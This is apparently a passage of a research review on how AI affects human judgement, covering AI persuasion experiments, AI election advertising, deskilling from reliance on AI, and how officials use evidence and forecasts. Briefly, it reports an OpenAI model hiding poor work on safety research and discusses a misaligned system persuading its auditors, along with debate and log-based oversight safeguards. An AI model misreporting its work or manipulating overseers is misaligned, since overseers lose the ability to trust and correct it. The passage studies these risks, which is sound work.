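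The truth did better in two other respects. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants who talked with one of four newer models also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The case against a theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. The case for it raised that proportion by at most nine points, and even that rise could be due to chance. A false belief may therefore spread less widely than the private ratings suggest, though a laboratory head can act on a private belief without posting about it.

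Telling the model to use accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So developers can make models more persuasive when they argue for the truth than when they argue against it, but most had not done so.

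The constrained GPT-4o could still mislead people by paltering, which means choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Most conspiracy theories in the experiment also had well-documented rebuttals that the model could use. A dispute about whether a new AI system is safe may have no such record, in which case an accuracy rule would do less to favour true claims.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

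The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), had identified 164 such advertisements by early September. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported 220 videos and $137 million in spending by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. Deck (2026), in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later total of $187 million and attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

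These sums measure what campaigns paid to promote the advertisements, not how many votes the advertisements changed. They also cover very different uses of AI. Some campaigns used it in place of stock footage of a handshake, while Ken Paxton's Texas Senate campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Shortly before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was still unknown. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such advertisements can backfire, because Americans distrust AI.

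By mid-July 2026, political action committees focused on AI had also spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets reported by the radio station WYSU (2026). Groups tied to the industry hoped to shape future regulation. This was open campaigning that voters and journalists could examine. It shows that companies think public opinion and legislators' seats are worth paying for, but it isn't evidence of covert manipulation by AI.

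Sceptics have good reasons to think that the danger to public opinion is overstated. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The much larger *Levers* experiments also found that tailoring adds little, but they found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for tailoring than for conversation.

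The better argument is that, for everyone except chatbot developers, getting people to listen is probably a bigger obstacle than making the AI more persuasive. Nearly all the participants were paid to talk about politics with an AI. If a campaign gets 2% of voters to have a conversation as effective as those in the contest with human experts, the average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.26 points, or by 0.04 points if the campaign stops and the effect fades as it did in the follow-up. Opponents will also run their own campaigns. A developer that quietly biased its own chatbot would not have to recruit anyone, because hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week.

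### Persuading the people who decide

Attention is much less of an obstacle when the target is one person. A laboratory head who consults an AI adviser every day gives it more time than any participant in these experiments did. It also matters less that the effect fades over ten months if the head approves a release that same afternoon. The reassuring results about elections therefore don't apply to a critical decision inside a company.

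The experiments give some indication of who is more vulnerable to AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that people with more education were slightly harder to persuade, frequent users of AI were somewhat harder, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Many executives and officials probably belong to all three groups. In the contest between AI and human experts, knowledge of the issue gave modest protection. AI's lead over people was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. However, the participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas a minister has staff who can check a claim and rivals who will point out a mistake.

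The experiments show that AI models are able to mislead people, but not whether they would be inclined to mislead their overseers, because the researchers told the models what to argue. The OpenAI model that hid its poor work on safety research is some evidence of that inclination, though it did not try to talk anyone into a decision. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could use its persuasive skill on the people who audit it, which is more worrying because their participants failed to notice false claims.

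One proposed safeguard is to have two models argue opposite sides while a person judges. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* cites experiments in which truth had an advantage in such debates, but cautions that their design strictly favoured it. An overseer who can open the logs is in a similarly favourable position, while one who must rely on the model's own account of them is closer to the position of the participants who talked about conspiracies.

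### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real, a benefit called the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that recordings can be forged, a guilty person can call a genuine one a forgery and hope to be believed.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has hidden a serious AI incident. If it has, there is a 50% chance that a recording of the incident leaks. If it hasn't, there is a 1% chance that somebody circulates a convincing fake. When a recording appears, the regulator should be 93% sure that the company hid an incident. If easier forgery raises the chance of a fake to 25%, the same recording should leave the regulator only 33% sure. The company can then deny even a genuine recording with some plausibility.

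The regulator in this example is reasoning correctly, so telling people to be more sceptical would not help. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps to run the Wesleyan Media Project, told Fortune he worries that voters who no longer know what to believe may simply decide to believe nothing. In AI policy, such disbelief would favour whoever benefits from inaction, because people have to believe a warning before they act on it.

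### What the defences can do

Provenance marks are the most direct answer to the liar's dividend. A camera or editing program attaches a digital signature that records a file's origin and edits, and a viewer's software checks the signature. If this brought the chance of a convincing fake back to 1%, and genuine recordings kept their signatures, the regulator could again be 93% sure.

But a screenshot or a new upload can remove the signature, so its absence proves little. Whistleblowers may also remove it because it could identify them. A signature shows only where a recording came from, and a genuine video can still mislead people. A chatbot's written arguments usually carry no mark.

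Disclosure rules require campaigns or companies to say when they have used AI. The United States has no federal disclosure rule for political advertisements. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, describe a patchwork of state laws that lets many advertisers use AI without disclosing it. More than 70% of the 220 videos found by October carried no disclosure.

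Full compliance might not protect viewers much either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested "AI" and "human" labels on debunking conversations and concluded that the chatbot worked despite being seen as AI. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI intended to change their minds made little difference. Disclosure can still help journalists and regulators learn who is running a campaign.

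Crowd-written notes let platform users add context to misleading posts. On X, a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to control the system. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a correction can work well under ideal conditions. After the unguarded GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims reduced belief in the theory by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

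That correction was immediate, detailed and addressed to one person. A public note is short, and many people will have seen the post before enough raters agree on the note. On the most divisive subjects, raters may never agree. Notes also can't correct what a chatbot tells a minister in private, because raters can't see the conversation.

Warning people in advance can make them more careful about manipulation, but it can also make them resist honest persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, and was instructed not to deceive. A warning that it was politically biased made people harder to persuade, which protected their misconceptions. A company could likewise accuse an honest AI adviser of bias to get regulators to ignore it.

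Developers can also build the defence into the model, as the accuracy instruction and GPT-5.2 show. This covers the private conversations that notes and advertising rules miss, but only when people use models whose developers have done this. In the *Levers* experiments, additional training made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could use such a model to avoid the safeguards in commercial ones.

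People who oversee AI systems, unlike the public, can set the terms of the conversation. Much of AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can produce, so an auditor could limit a model to a few short claims, each with a link to the log that supports it. This procedure is inferred from the contest with the debaters and has not been tested. Even when restricted to human speed and length, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, so the auditor would also have to read the logs.

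## How everyday reliance on AI can weaken judgement

An auditor who reads a model's logs every week stays practised at spotting problems in them. If AI summaries replace that reading, the auditor can lose the skill even if no one tries to mislead them. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) covers both this kind of unintended harm and deliberate manipulation. Its 30 authors include Seger, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several of the researchers who ran the persuasion experiments.

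Researchers describe three ways AI could damage humanity's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The first is persuasion and manipulation. The second is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems keep drawing on each other's output until both work with a narrower range of ideas.

### Handing over the thinking

Offloading tasks to AI harms judgement gradually. When someone lets an AI do a task they could have done themselves, they save time but get less practice, so they become worse at the task and at noticing the AI's mistakes. Relying on the AI then seems more sensible, and they practise even less. The harm becomes apparent when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

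*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested the beginning of this sequence in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

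Part of that gap may have come from the experiment's design, which excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in how often participants skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

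Studies of learning also suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's performance without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on later exams without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a tutor avoided part of that loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly gave AI to some of 52 software developers during a learning task. Those who had it did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

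These are short-term effects, and most of them show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one. Participants in Liu's experiments did not forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The control group simply had more practice, and perhaps more patience left. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying. A minister's staff have more at stake, and they learned to do their jobs before they had AI.

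Misplaced confidence may take longer to correct than lost practice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed an AI's expressed confidence, and stayed high when they no longer had the AI. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Someone who has become less able and more confident is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

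### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the large bowel. A standard measure of its quality is how often the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen and was used only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

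Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before AI software was introduced with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Factors other than AI might explain the drop in adenoma detection. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they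 find.

The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods combined, too few to reveal a modest decline.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed reliably from its starting rate.

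Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when software was marking the growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker might search less on days without it, and recover the habit later. AI also never improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial also can't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for this group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

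The evidence for longer periods is weaker. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilot. It also fits a model of forgetting to several kinds of skill. The fitted rates differ by a factor of about 25, so a classroom result is a poor guide to how quickly an intelligence analyst's skills would decline. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy reported getting slower at planning without AI, and one doctor now makes at least one plan a week by hand to stay in practice. The staff's reports are self-assessments, but they come from daily work rather than a 15-minute session.

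### The school in Minab

People who haven't lost any skill can also rely too much on AI, for instance when they are too rushed to use their skills. This may have happened in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

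Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these statements could not be checked against an official account.

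The causes named in the press are separate failures. Outdated intelligence can mislead a planner working with paper maps, and officers ignored warnings long before AI. Blaming over-reliance means claiming that somebody would have caught the error if they had trusted the system less. The pace of the strikes does not prove this. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers working 12 hours each would have had an average of 72 minutes per target.

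Amodei's point about the human decision doesn't disprove it either, because a person who approves whatever the system proposes still makes the final decision. Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which erroneous AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Investigators could learn more from Maven's records: what it displayed about the school, how old that information was, how long the reviewer looked at it, and how often reviewers rejected a target.

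### Feedback loops

A feedback loop starts when people publish ideas they got from an AI system. Developers train the next models on that text, other AI systems search it for answers, and readers mistake it for independent confirmation of the ideas. Yang and colleagues think such loops are already making ideas more alike and may also split society into groups with little in common.

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues distinguish two dangers. In belief homogenisation, many people rely on similarly trained models, and public debate loses variety. In belief reinforcement, each person's private conversations with a flattering chatbot strengthen the views they already hold. Both could happen at once if a society ends up with a few standard positions and people never change theirs.

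Some of the voting and forecasting results fit the first pattern. The chatbots kept matching Dutch voters with the same two parties, and the AI forecaster's answers closely tracked prediction-market prices. If traders consult that forecaster, the price and the forecast will seem to confirm each other, although neither has added any information.

A simple model shows how a warning could fade when AI learns from articles partly written by AI. Suppose 20% of the articles about a new AI system mention a certain danger. AI writes half of each new batch of articles and mentions the danger half as often as the previous batch did. People write the other half and mention it as often as the previous batch did. The share of articles that mention the danger then falls by a quarter each round, and after five rounds it is under 5%, even though nobody has refuted the danger.

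Now suppose the human writers investigate for themselves, and so keep mentioning the danger in 20% of their articles. The overall share of articles that mention it settles at about 13%. In this model, independent human work keeps the warning in circulation, so losing that work to offloading is one way that offloading and feedback loops could make each other worse.

Institutions could also misread the public. Officials who invite comments on a proposed rule have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the subject and knows it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that such letters no longer show this when everyone uses AI to write, even if every letter comes from a real person and is within the rules. A regulator consulting on AI safety might then struggle to find a letter from an engineer who has seen a fault.

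The evidence of harm is weaker here than for offloading. Similar answers are not necessarily worse, since a model that steers everyone away from the same false rumour also reduces variety. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that when AI turns specialist knowledge into a standard form, it can connect fields that previously had no contact. For example, a biosecurity expert could learn from aviation accident investigators. This argument is also theoretical, and it depends on specialists continuing to produce knowledge that AI can connect.

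### Tools that satisfy, and trust that lasts

Tools built specifically to improve reasoning are not exempt. Forethought's two main worries about them are epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in.

Misalignment can begin with an ordinary measure of quality. Suppose a developer trains a tool for policy analysts on their ratings of its explanations. Analysts prefer tidy explanations to ones that leave awkward evidence unresolved, so training makes tidy explanations more common, ratings rise, and the developer concludes that the tool is improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it.

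Developers could have a second AI check the first, but the second may share its faults. Forethought asks how to ensure that such errors shrink as AI systems train and grade one another, and has no settled answer. The mistakes could be very large. In Forethought's example, humanity hands the universe to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreats ones that are.

Trust lock-in can occur without such a subtle error. Someone with an agenda might offer a supposedly neutral fact-checker, or a mediocre product might arrive first and recommend itself over its rivals. People trust tools that many others already use, so wide adoption leads to more adoption.

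The tool can also distort how people judge its competitors. Suppose an official believes everything tool A says about a set of yes-or-no questions. A is right on 80% of them. Tool B is right on 90%, and its errors are unrelated to A's. The two tools will agree on 74% of the questions, so the official will think that A is always right and that B is right only 74% of the time. B seems worse because the official counts its disagreements with A as errors, even where A is wrong. In this way, a tool can keep a small early advantage for years, whether it is good or bad.

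Testing the tools on questions with independently verified answers would end this lock-in. If the official scored both on a hundred events whose outcomes were already known, B would get about 90 right and A about 80. Forethought suggests training some models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on later events whose outcomes the models don't know.

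For other tools, it recommends records that outsiders can audit, and public evaluation by organisations that can't afford to build tools but have better incentives than the companies that do. It also warns that people who worry about lock-in could worsen it by holding back, because another tool will then get the advantage of being first.

### What AI gives back, and how to measure the balance

Yang and colleagues accept that AI could also improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though they don't expect this to happen by default. In medicine, some gains are already clear. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies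 with AI and 36.7% without. Novices who train with AI may keep some of the benefit. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A doctor who ignores good advice may miss a disease, as may one who follows bad advice. The effect on judgement also depends on how people use the time AI saves. A ministry that saves hours on summaries can spend them on its hardest judgements, or it can cut staff and lose the people who would have made those judgements.

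Finding the balance takes more than a comparison of work with and without AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they got used to it. They propose measuring four effects, which require four groups. With invented figures for officials assessing AI incidents, the groups might look like this:

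| Group of officials | Correct assessments today |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it all along | 76% |
| Had it until today, now work without it | 62% |

- Immediate effect: 80 − 70 = +10 points
- Habituation effect: 76 − 80 = −4 points
- Global effect: 76 − 70 = +6 points, the sum of the two above
- Skilling effect: 62 − 70 = −8 points

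AI helps these officials overall, even though they have become careless with it and worse without it. A trial that switched AI on and off for the same experienced users would compare 76% with 62% and find a benefit of 14 points, when the gain over their performance before they used AI is six. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials might likewise reflect doctors getting worse without AI. To address this, Wang and Baiocchi propose letting some people always have the tool and others never, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. Neither colonoscopy study had a group that never used AI.

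Outside a trial, an employer could set regular tasks without AI and record how often the AI fails, as *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes. With the figures above, officials who rely on AI do better on average unless it is unavailable in more than 43% of cases. The employer should also check whether the officials' mistakes are becoming more alike, because similar mistakes can make a group's decisions worse even when each member's judgement improves.

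An average of this kind could still mislead a laboratory. If its head has to decide whether the AI that normally advises the staff is safe to release, they can't rely on that AI's own opinion. The relevant comparison for that decision is 62% with 70%, and the laboratory would be better off if it had kept some people who still work without the AI.

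## How officials and executives respond to better information

Suppose the people in an AI lab who still work without AI find a serious flaw in the company's new model. Their finding improves safety only if someone with authority acts on it. Most experiments on whether decision-makers use new information took place in town halls, development banks and military colleges, and involved far easier choices than whether to release an AI system.

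### What Brazilian mayors did with research

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's national association of municipalities, covering 2,150 local governments. Brazilian mayors are useful to study because voters elect them directly and they control much of local policy, rather like a head of state.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, used tablets during breaks at the association's conferences. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. Most received the results free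 whatever they had bid, so the researchers could see how both keen and reluctant officials reacted.

The officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the trial's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.6 (in the standard units of such trials) and read about a gain of 0.3 would typically end up at 0.5. But 28% did not move at all and 15% moved in the wrong direction, although some of this may be rounding, because they could only answer in steps of 0.1. The officials trusted large trials more than small ones, but not by enough. The Colombian trial had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so by Hjort and colleagues' rough calculation it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's prior belief. Officials gave it less than twice as much.

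The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers, and about 38% of those invited came. Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% used some form of reminder, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

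This is good evidence that research can change what a government does, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points. Most invited mayors didn't attend, so each invitation raised adoption by only about four points. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well. They deliberately chose a cheap, simple and uncontroversial policy that brought the mayor more revenue.

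### Why American cities dropped measures that worked

Even a government that has tested a measure itself may not adopt it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve official letters and emails. City staff had helped to design each trial and had already cleared any political obstacles. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested idea in 27% of cases.

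DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 118 experts to predict the results. The experts were roughly right about the overall rate and wrong about the reasons:

| Type of trial | Experts' prediction | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The idea had no benefit or did harm | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| It seemed to help, but chance could explain it | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| It clearly helped | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
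| The trial used a new letter or email | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The trial changed an existing one | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The study had so few trials that it could have missed a rise in adoption of as much as 25 percentage points when a trial showed a clear benefit, so the first three rows don't prove that cities ignore evidence. The gap between new and existing letters is too large to be due to chance, and it was about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared departments within the same city.

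The researchers attribute cities' failure to keep using effective ideas mainly to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter about unpaid fines only has to change the wording. If it wrote a new letter for the trial, somebody has to arrange for staff to keep sending it, and departments that didn't adopt their new letters usually ended up sending nothing. Printing costs don't seem to be the reason, since the pattern was similar for emails. When asked what would help, city employees rated priority from decision-makers above money, staff and training, and put stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. The cities gained about a third of the improvement they would have seen from keeping every effective idea.

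Companies don't clearly do better, even though they can profit from good evidence. In earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues collected, 14% of 132 Pakistani football manufacturers adopted a more efficient way of making balls after researchers showed it to them. None of ten sites at an American car rental firm adopted a recommended pricing change. Indian textile plants performed better after working with consultants, and were using 46% of the recommended management practices nine years later. These businesses are very different from an AI laboratory, but their managers also had commercial reasons to use what they learned.

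### Good news and false precision

People who read the evidence may also misread it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Before seeing any results, the government officials expected development programmes to work better than the researchers did. The officials were also more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

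All three groups then changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. They could expect an effect almost 10% larger than people who start from the same beliefs and weigh evidence correctly would, and their range of uncertainty could be 31% too narrow.

More studies won't necessarily correct a bias towards good news. Suppose studies of a programme alternate between gains of one point and five, so that the average is three. If an official moves halfway towards each encouraging result but only a quarter of the way towards each discouraging one, their estimate will eventually alternate between about 3.4 and 4.2. A laboratory head who treated safety tests the same way would remain too optimistic however many tests the engineers ran.

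The Brazilian experiment found no such preference for good news, so the preference may depend on the setting. Both studies found that officials neglect precision. Vivalt and Coville found two partial remedies. People paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval, and they responded more to new results when they also saw the range containing the middle half of the likely values.

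### Numbers or words

Intelligence analysts have traditionally written "likely" or "very likely" instead of giving a percentage. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood. One argument for this practice is that numbers make guesses look scientific, and so encourage leaders to take risks.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the argument on 407 national security professionals, most of them American military officers, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, with its chances stated either in words or in percentages. They then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

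Giving the odds as percentages did not make participants more willing to take risks. In the main group of 208, percentages had no clear overall effect on support for acting but increased willingness to wait. The other 199 participants read only about a hostage rescue with middling odds. With percentages, their average support for the rescue fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and their support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The main group's support for the same rescue fell by a similar amount, so the effect may be specific to operations of that kind.

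This is mildly reassuring about Taleb's worry that forecasts create a false sense of security. But caution about a proposed action is safer only if the action is the dangerous option. Hesitation can delay a company's release of a model, but it can also delay a regulator's emergency halt and let the company carry on.

Writing down numbers had a worse effect than reading them. When participants estimated probabilities, those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was largest among the least accurate participants. Friedman and colleagues suggest that training might correct this. Until it does, a laboratory would be wise to get its percentages from people or systems with a tested record rather than from managers without one.

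Verbal estimates of probability are imprecise. Interviewers for *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) asked policy experts what "moderately likely" meant, and most answers ranged from 50% to 75%. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%.

### A prediction market with few readers

The US government has sponsored forecasting projects since the 1990s and has had trouble keeping them going. In 2003 it canceled a planned market in political events after an outcry about people betting on national security. In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on their classified network, using points instead of money. If a contract that paid one point for a North Korean nuclear test traded at 0.6, the price implied a 60% chance of a test.

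About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market, and later analysis found them more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Yet *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. None of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from Tetlock's tournament into finished reports.

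The market failed partly because no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it over for a while, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided their job was to develop new methods rather than operate mature ones, and funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects, and sorted their explanations:

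- 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who had built careers on knowing a region had little reason to promote a tool that gave a junior colleague's guess the same weight, and some feared that managers would use their scores against them.
- 56% said that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities.
- 48% said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.
- Only 8% blamed software that was hard to use or methods that were hard to understand.

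The interviewees were not a random sample, since the researchers found many of them through earlier forecasting projects. Their answers also conflict with what officials said when Ciocca and colleagues asked how they would like to receive forecasts. Most of those officials wanted percentages, and some wanted them in the president's daily briefing. Officials may ask for percentages in an interview and still ignore them when a decision is due. They may also have had little use for the percentages they were getting, because a minister who knows how likely a leader is to lose office by June still has to work out what to do about it.

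The British government opened its forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Within about a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November 2021 they had made 19,000. Their only reward is a place in the rankings. Ciocca and colleagues present the platform as a possible model for the United States, whose own market also had thousands of participants. Their figures measure participation but don't show how many ministers use the forecasts.

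The National Intelligence Council announced a new American crowd-forecasting effort in 2021. A public platform called INFER opened in February 2022, and versions for government staff were to follow. People interviewed for the *Roadmap* gave an average probability of 74% that the government would adopt such a platform within five to ten years. In December 2024, *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) was still urging the US government to use crowd forecasts for national security.

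### Four ways to build forecasts into decisions

If officials don't go looking for forecasts, an organisation could make forecasts part of how it decides. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, describes four models, from the least to the most disruptive:

| Model | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Forecasters publish, and officials read what they like | Officials can pick the forecasts that suit them |
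| Early warning | Forecasters watch for one danger, such as mass killing, and alert officials | Officials have no part in the forecast and may ignore it |
| Policy evaluation | Forecasters estimate how likely each option is to succeed | Officials may resent the interference, and decisions take longer |
| Decision-making | Every factual claim in a proposal becomes a forecasting question | It would require a reorganisation that is not yet practical |

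The American prediction market followed the analytical model, and its history supports Spokojny's doubts about that model. Policy evaluation looks more promising for a laboratory, whose head might be choosing between releasing a model now, releasing it only to vetted customers, and waiting three months. The head would have to define a serious incident before forecasters could estimate the chance of one under each option. However, these conditional forecasts can mix the effect of a delay with the effect of whatever prompted it. Spokojny also concedes that nobody has rigorously studied how well such forecasts work in policymaking.

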